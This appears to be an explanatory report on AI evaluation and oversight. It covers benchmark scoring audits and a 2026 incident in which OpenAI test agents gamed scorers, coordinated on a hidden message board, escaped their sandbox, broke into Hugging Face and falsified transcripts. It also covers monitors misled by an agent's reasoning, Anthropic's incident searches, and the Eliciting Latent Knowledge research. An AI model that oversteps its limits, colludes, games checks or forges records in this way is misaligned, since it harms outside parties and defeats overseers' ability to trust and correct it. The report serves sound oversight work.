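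If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, there should be about 270 to 360 of them, but OpenAI's models had left only 198 unsolved. The designers may have overestimated the number of impossible tasks, or agents may have captured some flags without using the given flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they used it, so an evaluator who saw those passes would have concluded that the tasks were solvable.

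An impossible task encourages unintended solutions because nothing else can earn a reward. Suppose a pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Honest work scores 0, and so does a correct explanation of why the task is impossible. A shortcut with a 1% chance of passing has a higher expected score than either. The agent also never finishes the task, so with a large budget it can keep looking for shortcuts for days.

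Training can strengthen this habit. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and give it a particular update time. The site had no intended way to set the time, but the agent gave itself administrator rights and changed it. The scorer checked only the result, so training rewarded the agent for bypassing the limits of its environment. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. It also found that agents were more likely to join the message board on harder tasks and when they had more room to reason.

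The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, mentioned earlier, came partly from the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge's check. The task instructions also said that any other approach would count as a failure (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but many kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which did not raise their scores.

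If the agents had known how OpenAI's scorer worked, they might have submitted their flags and stopped. That would have spared Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded false successes on tasks that may have been impossible. Preventing both outcomes would have required a scorer that checked how the agents got their flags and an accepted way for the agents to give up.

### A worked audit

An evaluator can estimate how far a score is wrong by rechecking a sample of attempts. Suppose that an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. A reviewer picks 20 of the passes at random, reads the transcripts, and finds that 5 are false. The estimated number of true successes is then

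70 × 15/20 = 52.5

or about 52. With only 20 passes checked, this estimate is rough. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of 11% to 47% for the share of false passes, which leaves roughly 37 to 62 true successes. Allowing for the fact that the reviewer has already checked 20 of the 70 narrows this slightly, to about 40 to 61. Even if all 20 passes had been genuine, the Wilson interval would still allow for about 11 false ones among the 70.

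The range accounts only for chance in choosing the sample. It is valid only if the reviewer recognises every false pass, which is doubtful if the agent remembered an answer from training and did not mention it. It also doesn't show how much the result would vary if the agent attempted the tasks again.

The 30 failures need checking too, because the scorer may have rejected correct solutions and some tasks may be impossible. Other failures may have little to do with ability. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged that the flaw it was given could not be exploited. When that judgment was right, the agent had given the best possible answer but was still marked as failing. The reviewer should also look for runs cut short by a broken tool and for any harm the agent did during a run.

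Suppose the reviewer checks 15 of the 30 failures and finds 3 correct solutions and 3 impossible tasks, which scales up to an estimated 6 of each among all 30. The agent then has about 58 true successes on 94 solvable tasks, a success rate of 62%. The rate would be a little higher if some of the false passes were also on impossible tasks, because those tasks would be removed from the total too.

The corrected rate is not far from the original 70%, because the false passes and false failures partly cancel out. But the scorer was wrong about roughly 24 of the 100 attempts. If these attempts had been used in training, it would have rewarded about 18 false solutions and given no reward for 6 correct ones.

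### Choosing the checks

Rechecking attempts finds faults after the run. Designers can find many of them earlier, but each method misses something.

| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution, which the designer runs through the scorer | An expert has to solve every task | Shows that one solution exists and passes, but does not reveal shortcuts or whether other correct solutions fail |
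| A run by an agent that does nothing | Very low | Finds only tasks that an agent can pass without any effort |
| Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see or change | Somebody has to write them and keep them secret | They may demand things that the task description never mentions |
| Human review of tasks and transcripts | Many hours of skilled work | Reviewers overlook faults, and a sample may miss rare ones |
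| An accepted way for the agent to report a broken task | Somebody has to investigate each report | The agent may give up on hard tasks, or prefer a shortcut to a report |

A reference solution is the most direct evidence that a task is possible, but it is hardest to get for the most difficult tasks. ExploitGym does not have one for every task, because working attacks are so hard to build. Wang and colleagues point out an advantage of this, which is that models cannot learn solutions that are not public. Where a reference solution exists, the designer has to prevent the agent from accessing it, or the agent can use it as another shortcut.

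The first check should be a run with an agent that does nothing, because it takes almost no effort. It would have exposed the fault in τ-bench and another in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, where an AI judge accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer. Trial runs with real agents can reveal less obvious faults. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious of one type of attack in CVE-Bench because agents consistently succeeded at it. They found that agents could reach a server directly when they should have had to make the target website contact it. Closing this route lowered the success rate by 10%.

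Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write code that passes the tests without doing the task. But if the tests check for something the description leaves out, an honest agent has to guess the missing requirement, and the agent most likely to meet it is one that has seen the answer. The designer can reduce this problem by asking people who haven't seen the tests to solve the task from the description alone, then checking whether their solutions pass.

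Human review can miss many flawed tasks even when several experts check each one. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the remaining error rate at 5–10%, and OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks. The later reviewers could concentrate on tasks that a capable model kept failing. Repeating the review when stronger models arrive can therefore reveal faults that were hard to notice earlier.

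AI judges can read far more transcripts than people can. Wang and colleagues tested two of them on 58 ExploitGym runs that human experts had labelled. One judge agreed with the experts on every run, and the other agreed on 56 and wrongly passed the other two. Even a judge with a perfect record on 58 runs could still have an error rate of about 5%. For most models, the researchers therefore used both judges and had people review the cases where they disagreed, which were 19 of 313.

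AI agents can also attack a benchmark before anyone uses it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks to under 10% on four benchmarks. Such attacks reveal lenient scorers and shortcuts, but they cannot show that a task is possible or that the scorer accepts every correct solution.

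OpenAI says it is expanding its use of scorers that reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The size of the reward matters. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a correct report that the task is broken earns 0.5. An agent that is 90% sure the task is broken can expect 0.45 points from reporting it and at most 0.1 from honest work. But a shortcut with a 60% chance of passing is worth 0.6, so the agent would still do better by cheating. If a correct report earned a full point, reporting would be worth 0.9 and beat the shortcut. However, an agent that was only 60% sure would then also do better to report the task than to try to solve it, and the evaluator would learn nothing about its ability on the tasks that were solvable.

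To give this reward, the evaluator has to know which tasks are broken, and nobody has a complete list for a benchmark such as ExploitGym. One partial solution is to include some tasks that the designer has deliberately made impossible. The evaluator can then score reports on those tasks with certainty, and any pass on them must be false. These tasks also tempt agents to look for a way around the rules, so the evaluator should run them only in an environment whose isolation has been tested.

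## Watching the run and connecting the warning signs

Checks before a run cannot cover everything an agent will do, so someone also has to watch the run and act on what they see. At OpenAI, a team saw agents getting past their isolation more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Other staff saw further signs in June and July, but the company did not recognise what had happened until July 20.

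### What monitors, network logs and transcripts can reveal

A live monitor can stop an action before it does harm. In August 2026, Anthropic described a new one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. But a live monitor has to flag or allow an action before anyone can see its effects, and a false alarm ends a legitimate run.

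A network log records which machines an agent contacted, when, and how much data moved. It does not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing, but it reveals little about the agent's purpose. A scan of a company's real servers can look much like a scan of practice targets. What a log shows also depends on where connections are recorded. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server, which they had permission to use. A log of connections leaving their sandboxes would have shown permitted traffic to that server, while a log of connections leaving the server would have shown the outside websites.

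Investigators can search transcripts again whenever they think of a new question, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred. The search also covers only the transcripts that somebody chose to include.

With all three methods, somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious. An overseer who believes agents cannot contact one another has no reason to write a rule that flags messages between them.

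### OpenAI's warning signs from May to July

In spring 2026, OpenAI believed that in most of its test and training runs, agents could reach the internet only where their task allowed it, through a controlled service. It also believed that agents working on separate tasks in these runs could not communicate. Many of these agents shared a single set of login details for the package server.

On May 12, an agent in training needed a file that was missing from its task, and left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the shared login made this possible without any security flaw. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

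Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission, so at least one team had evidence against both beliefs. OpenAI could then have treated every run that used the server as possibly online and in contact with other runs. It could also have checked what its training was rewarding, since the message board had begun in training runs. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what happened to its observation.

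On June 27, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps scanning a network looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test, but neither the message board nor the rest of OpenAI's network was part of any ExploitGym task. Stopping the run until somebody had closed both routes would have been safer. A closer look might also have revealed that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before.

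Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. An alert followed on July 5, and incident responders found user accounts and software that the agents had added. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and set up a fresh copy without the shared login. They also blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and reported it to the server's maker. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

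Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or did not understand its significance. They treated the incident as a compromised server and continued to believe that agents worked alone. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to test from inside a sandbox whether agents could still exchange messages or reach the internet. It also needed to examine the agents, because the internal research model that later led the attack had been in training while the message board and internet connection were available, and a fresh server could not undo what it had learned.

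Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face found the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sorts signals from the company's security records, and several of those signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and described it as driven by AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found its agents in control of one of its own servers, which was reason enough to search its records for traffic to Hugging Face.

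On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They did not yet see a link to Hugging Face. The alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the earlier break-in, so it was partly luck that OpenAI started looking when it did.

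The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server. Neither company could make sense of its records without the other's. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and it publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

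### Why the signs did not add up

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight does make the pattern look clearer than it was, since a port sweep during a hacking test, a crashed server and a break-in at a supplier each have an ordinary explanation. But staff did not have to interpret the sightings in May and June, because they had directly observed agents doing things that OpenAI believed the agents could not do.

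The inventory of routes described earlier would have given staff a place to record this. The team that saw the message board in May could have changed the entry for communication with other runs from "closed" to "open", and the people who restarted the evaluations in July would have seen the change if they had checked the inventory first. A list of security alerts is not a substitute, because it is organised by event and staff can close an alert without correcting the mistaken belief.

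OpenAI used to monitor chains of thought mainly when employees used coding agents, but it has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what the agents had done. An earlier alert would also not have been enough by itself, since the June 27 alert reached staff two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

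A change in how staff respond may matter more. If OpenAI's safety, security and research staff receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the agents were using the server in unintended ways, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is also defining which events staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs, and who has the authority to stop a run.

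### What METR could and could not establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They had seven questions to answer about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 or later. Wijk and colleagues say their investigation excluded OpenAI's response, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the earlier events in training and the later attack on its infrastructure. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore rests on the company's own report.

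METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators also did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Within that scope, they found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could establish this only because OpenAI widened their access. At first it gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in's steps. That search was more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than those that only exchanged messages. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board's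 location.

The investigators then checked how complete this collection was. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Anyone who searches transcripts can use the same check if a second record of the events exists. The check does not cover agents that communicated elsewhere, and the investigators found that some had, including on a smaller board that had started about five hours before the main one.

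Most of the transcripts were very long, and three people could not have read them in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule this out.

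The investigators' count of the messages is therefore more certain than their account of the agents' motives. The count comes from a copy of the board, although AI agents helped to sort its entries. The AI analysis classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, but the investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

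### When agents can alter the record

Some of the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection.

All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but printed another. Their automated search missed several cases they knew about, so the true number is probably higher. A more careful forgery would have been harder to detect, but the method did leave a trace, because the transcript recorded the actions the agent had to take to set it up.

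OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its scorers and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guess that a scoring model would have read the same kind of transcripts. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but the two reports do not establish whether they do.

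The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, so they consider it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. They had no transcripts from July 19 to check this against.

A record without signs of misconduct is weaker evidence that none occurred if the agent can change that record. Overseers can reduce this problem by copying each entry, as it is made, to a place the agent cannot access. They can also compare the transcript with a log kept by another part of the system. If the transcript shows a ten-minute pause and the network log shows a large upload during that time, overseers should investigate the discrepancy.

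The chains of thought were more useful here than the record of actions. The agents wrote openly about their plans to falsify tool outputs, and the investigators saw little sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that read only the commands and their outputs would have missed the most direct evidence of these plans.

### Anthropic's searches for similar incidents

Anthropic had no live alert to follow up, so when it began its review on July 23, it had to choose which past runs to examine. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents, the earliest from April.

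This selection left out some runs that had also been online. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing runs included the January incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

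The incidents happened because people were wrong about which runs could reach the internet, and the search for them started from a new judgment on the same question. If that judgment wrongly classed a run as offline, nobody looked at the transcript that would have contained evidence of the mistake. The January incident was not among the 141,006 runs Anthropic read, so Anthropic could not have found it by reading them more carefully.

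Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with those from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first checked every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that this check selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

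The wider search depended much less on anyone's beliefs about the sandboxes, because it looked for traces of a connection in the transcripts. It still required an idea of what those traces look like. An agent that reached an outside system through an internal address, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server, might leave fewer such traces.

Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but it is a small test. A search that detects 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The four also came from environments built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search works on unfamiliar kinds of incident.

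### Monitors misled by an agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had found in July. One of these monitors uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after a run and a second filter to check what the model flags. Anthropic designed it mainly to detect sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions.

This monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor treated the activity as permitted because Mythos 5 stated that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, tool calls and results.

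The monitor relied on extra information from the agent to decide whether the targets were real, and so adopted the false belief the agent had expressed about the environment. More information normally helps an evaluator, but it can mislead one when it comes from the agent being evaluated, whether or not the agent intends it to.

Removing the chain of thought is not a general solution, as the internal research model's run shows. The monitor caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, tool calls or results, perhaps because the rest of the transcript gave little sign that anyone had been harmed.

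Anthropic tried two other safeguards it normally uses in its products. Auto mode, part of its coding tool Claude Code, checks actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones. The cyber classifiers look for hacking activity of any kind.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor, with chain of thought | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the run after the model described the harm |
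| Transcript monitor, without chain of thought | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

The cyber classifiers appear to do best, but they reacted to the opening instructions, which described an attack, before the models had done anything. They would therefore have stopped any hacking test. Auto mode has the opposite problem and blocks too little. It was instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suggests that the internal research model's actions looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

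The percentages of flagged actions also need to be compared with those from harmless hacking tests. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so a 1% rate still means about 19 flags. Whether that many would lead somebody to investigate depends on how many the monitor raises in a harmless test of the same length. The 50% rate without the chain of thought needs the same comparison, because harmless hacking tests also consist largely of attacks.

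Anthropic reports that its new live monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. The monitor's designers already knew about the incidents when they built it, so this result is better evidence that it would catch the same behaviour again than that it would catch something new.

### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

Some of the incidents disclosed that summer were discovered while they were happening or within days, all through ordinary security tools. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine, Hugging Face combined signals from its security records, and OpenAI received an alert about unusual account activity. None of these discoveries required anyone to read or believe an agent's reasoning. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for anywhere from weeks to about six months.

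These tools work best when the rule is simple. If a test is supposed to be offline, any connection to an outside address breaks the rule, even if the agent thinks the address is simulated. Mythos 5's explanations could not have influenced such a check. If the test allows internet access, the monitor has to decide which outside connections are acceptable, and it may need to know what the agent is trying to do.

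A monitor that does not rely on what the agent reports may still be vulnerable to the agent. Axios and OpenAI both report that on July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. Reading a monitor's credentials does not disable the monitor, but it may let an agent try to. Overseers should therefore keep the monitor's credentials and records on systems that agents cannot reach from their environment.

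Anthropic advises its testing partners to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity together, and to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise. The limits should be phrased as instructions, as in the agent's prompt, because a monitor told "this environment is offline" may dismiss signs of a live connection.

Anthropic's results also suggest running the transcript monitor twice, with and without the chain of thought, and investigating if either version raises an alarm. Together, the two versions would have flagged all three incidents. Running both also produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber the real ones when incidents are rare. If one run in 10,000 involves a break-in and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each break-in. Reviewers then learn to expect that alarms are false. Anthropic found that its reviewers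 had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Overseers can sort many of these alarms with a simple second check. If a transcript monitor flags a supposed attack on an outside company, they can look in the network log to see whether the agent contacted an outside address. The log doesn't record what happened on the other machine, though. In the internal research model's run, the clearest sign of harm in the transcript was the model's own statement, and an overseer who disregarded everything the agent wrote would have missed it.

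## Getting an AI to report what it knows about hidden events

An agent's own statement may be the only evidence of an event missing from the logs. An overseer can ask the agent what happened, but also needs a reason to believe the answer. Researchers call what a model represents internally about a situation but does not report "latent knowledge". In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report such knowledge honestly, even when nobody can check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano led, published the report.

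### The vault and the camera

Their example is a vault that contains a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI operates the vault's complicated security equipment. The AI relies on a model called the predictor, which uses the footage so far to predict the video that the camera would record if the vault carried out a given plan. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best judgment.

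People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door when a thief approaches. If a plan has thousands of steps, they can only judge it by the video. A plan can then score well either by keeping the diamond safe or by putting a picture of it in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. A search that compares enough plans may find one of the second kind.

The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. If evaluators could ask it whether the video shows what is really happening in the room and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

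More cameras would also help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might fool every sensor at once. Even a guard who visits the vault is a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI could overpower the guard and write the guard's report itself. They also consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways around them.

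### Two ways to answer the same questions

To ask the predictor questions, developers would attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer in words. They would first let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell what happened. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but clumsily enough for people to notice. Developers would then train the reporter by rewarding it for giving the same answers as people, hoping that it would also answer honestly about plans that people can't follow.

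Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight. The predictor has already inferred what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. But a reporter could also predict what a person would conclude from the video and give that as its answer. This kind of reporter is called a human simulator. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

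| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond after clumsily taping a photo of it over the lens | Tape, then a crooked photo | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond after replacing the camera's signal without a trace | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

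The two reporters give the same answers in every training case, so they get the same training scores. They differ only in the last case, the one where evaluators need help. There, a human simulator would tell evaluators what they would have concluded anyway, and the search would again favour plans that produce misleading camera footage.

Errors in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 questions and get 5 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while a perfect direct translator matches only 995, so training favors the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the problem is already hard without them.

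### When the AI and the evaluator use different concepts

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the evaluator both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Once some of the values are known, the net gives probabilities for the rest.

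The predictor takes the plan and the start of the video as given, then infers everything else, including the rest of the video. The evaluator, who uses a different net, sees the plan and the whole video and infers the variables they care about, such as where the diamond is.

A direct translator needs a rule for converting the predictor's variables into the evaluator's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the evaluator has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The translator can search the points for the diamond, then pick the matching value. A human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, enters them into a copy of the evaluator's net, and reports what that net infers.

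In this example the conversion is easy, but nobody knows how to find the right one in general for a network that learned its concepts in training. Someone's ontology is the set of concepts they use to describe the world, and Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right conversion "ontology identification". An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues were more worried about an AI whose internal workings don't resemble any concepts people would recognise. They were unsure how much this matters, and guessed that it could be anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

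Real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that works in general should also work in the simple case of a Bayes net. They also don't expect the messiness of real models to make honesty easier to train.

### Proposed repairs and how they fail

The report is structured as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker does not have to show that this world is likely. But in that world, the reporter must give a clearly wrong answer to a question that the model understands and has the information to answer correctly.

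One fix is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then provide the training answers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. Observers who think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will believe the video. A reporter that imitates the observers will then give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator will give right ones.

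The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws. It reasons better than any observer but still uses only human concepts, so it passes training. Later, the AI may fool the camera by using an undiscovered physical effect in its transistors, and this reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

AI assistants could help people learn about such effects, but this might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the AI. Training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it to people, so the predictor could continue to predict things that people don't understand.

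Another repair uses the same training answers but penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the penalty might favour the translator. The breaker responds with a larger predictor. The dictionary may grow with the predictor's net while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two.

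The breaker has a weaker case against penalising slow reporters. A direct translator can be faster because it reuses inferences the predictor has already made, while a human simulator has to make its own. Christiano and colleagues described situations in which this advantage is too small to matter, but they could not rule out a set of training questions that would make it decisive.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. A proposal could win by handling all the known counterexamples, even if it then failed on a new one. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

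One prize-winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might commit ten thefts, each time putting a false picture in front of the camera twice as fast as before. People watching the video can see the picture going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives almost the same account of the ninth and tenth thefts, but a human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

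To apply this penalty, developers have to measure how much the world has changed, most obviously by comparing the predictor's internal states. But the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the world it describes. Honest answers would then also change sharply after a small change in the internal states, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

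Other entrants considered pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond in place and one without. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could satisfy this by picking at random among the explanations that fit the video, so its answers would vary without tracking the truth. This idea earned only an honourable mention because the original report had already listed the features of the world that make it fail.

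### Why study the worst case

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of even one case where it would fail. They fear a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They also argue the approach is practical, because researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

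Real models may generalise honestly from easy questions to hard ones, in which case the breaker's worlds would never occur. In its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC accepted that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". The 2021 report argues that a method that works in the worst case would remove the need to rely on luck. Even without such a method, experimenters can use knowledge of how a reporter could fail to decide what to look for. This is a good reason to do the research, but not evidence that models will be dishonest. The breaker's worlds have no probabilities attached, so an overseer can't use them to decide how far to trust a particular model.

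The objection has some experimental support. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments from 2023 in which researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect answers. The strong model learned to avoid some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to learn errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user.

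Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee that an agent is honest. They consider an evaluator who rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all situations imitates the evaluator and is not honest.

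Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favour one fully capable agent over another, it may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. Suppose engineers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and label every example correctly. The agent could learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what the engineers would say. The two approaches would give different answers only on code with a fault that the engineers would miss.

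The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, and whether they favour honest ones has to be tested. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the evaluator use the same variables, so a difference in concepts would be an additional problem, and they offer no solution.

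### What followed the 2021 report

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution that works even in the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

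No solution appeared in that time. By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a different approach, which *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies to the same vault. It aims to separate cases in which the predictor expects the diamond to stay from those in which it expects someone to tamper with the cameras. It looks for signs that the network is producing its prediction in an unusual way, and does not need the network to explain the prediction in words.

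*Returning to ARC*, a more recent post by the organisation's executive director, describes its agenda as finding explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, then using them to detect and correct misalignment, which the director calls "an ambitious bet". Friedl and colleagues' theorem partly fulfils the other half of the 2021 hope by showing why feedback on answers cannot be enough. Christiano and colleagues had already suspected this, so they turned from better training answers to penalties that depend on a reporter's internal structure.

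### Experiments on models that answer falsely

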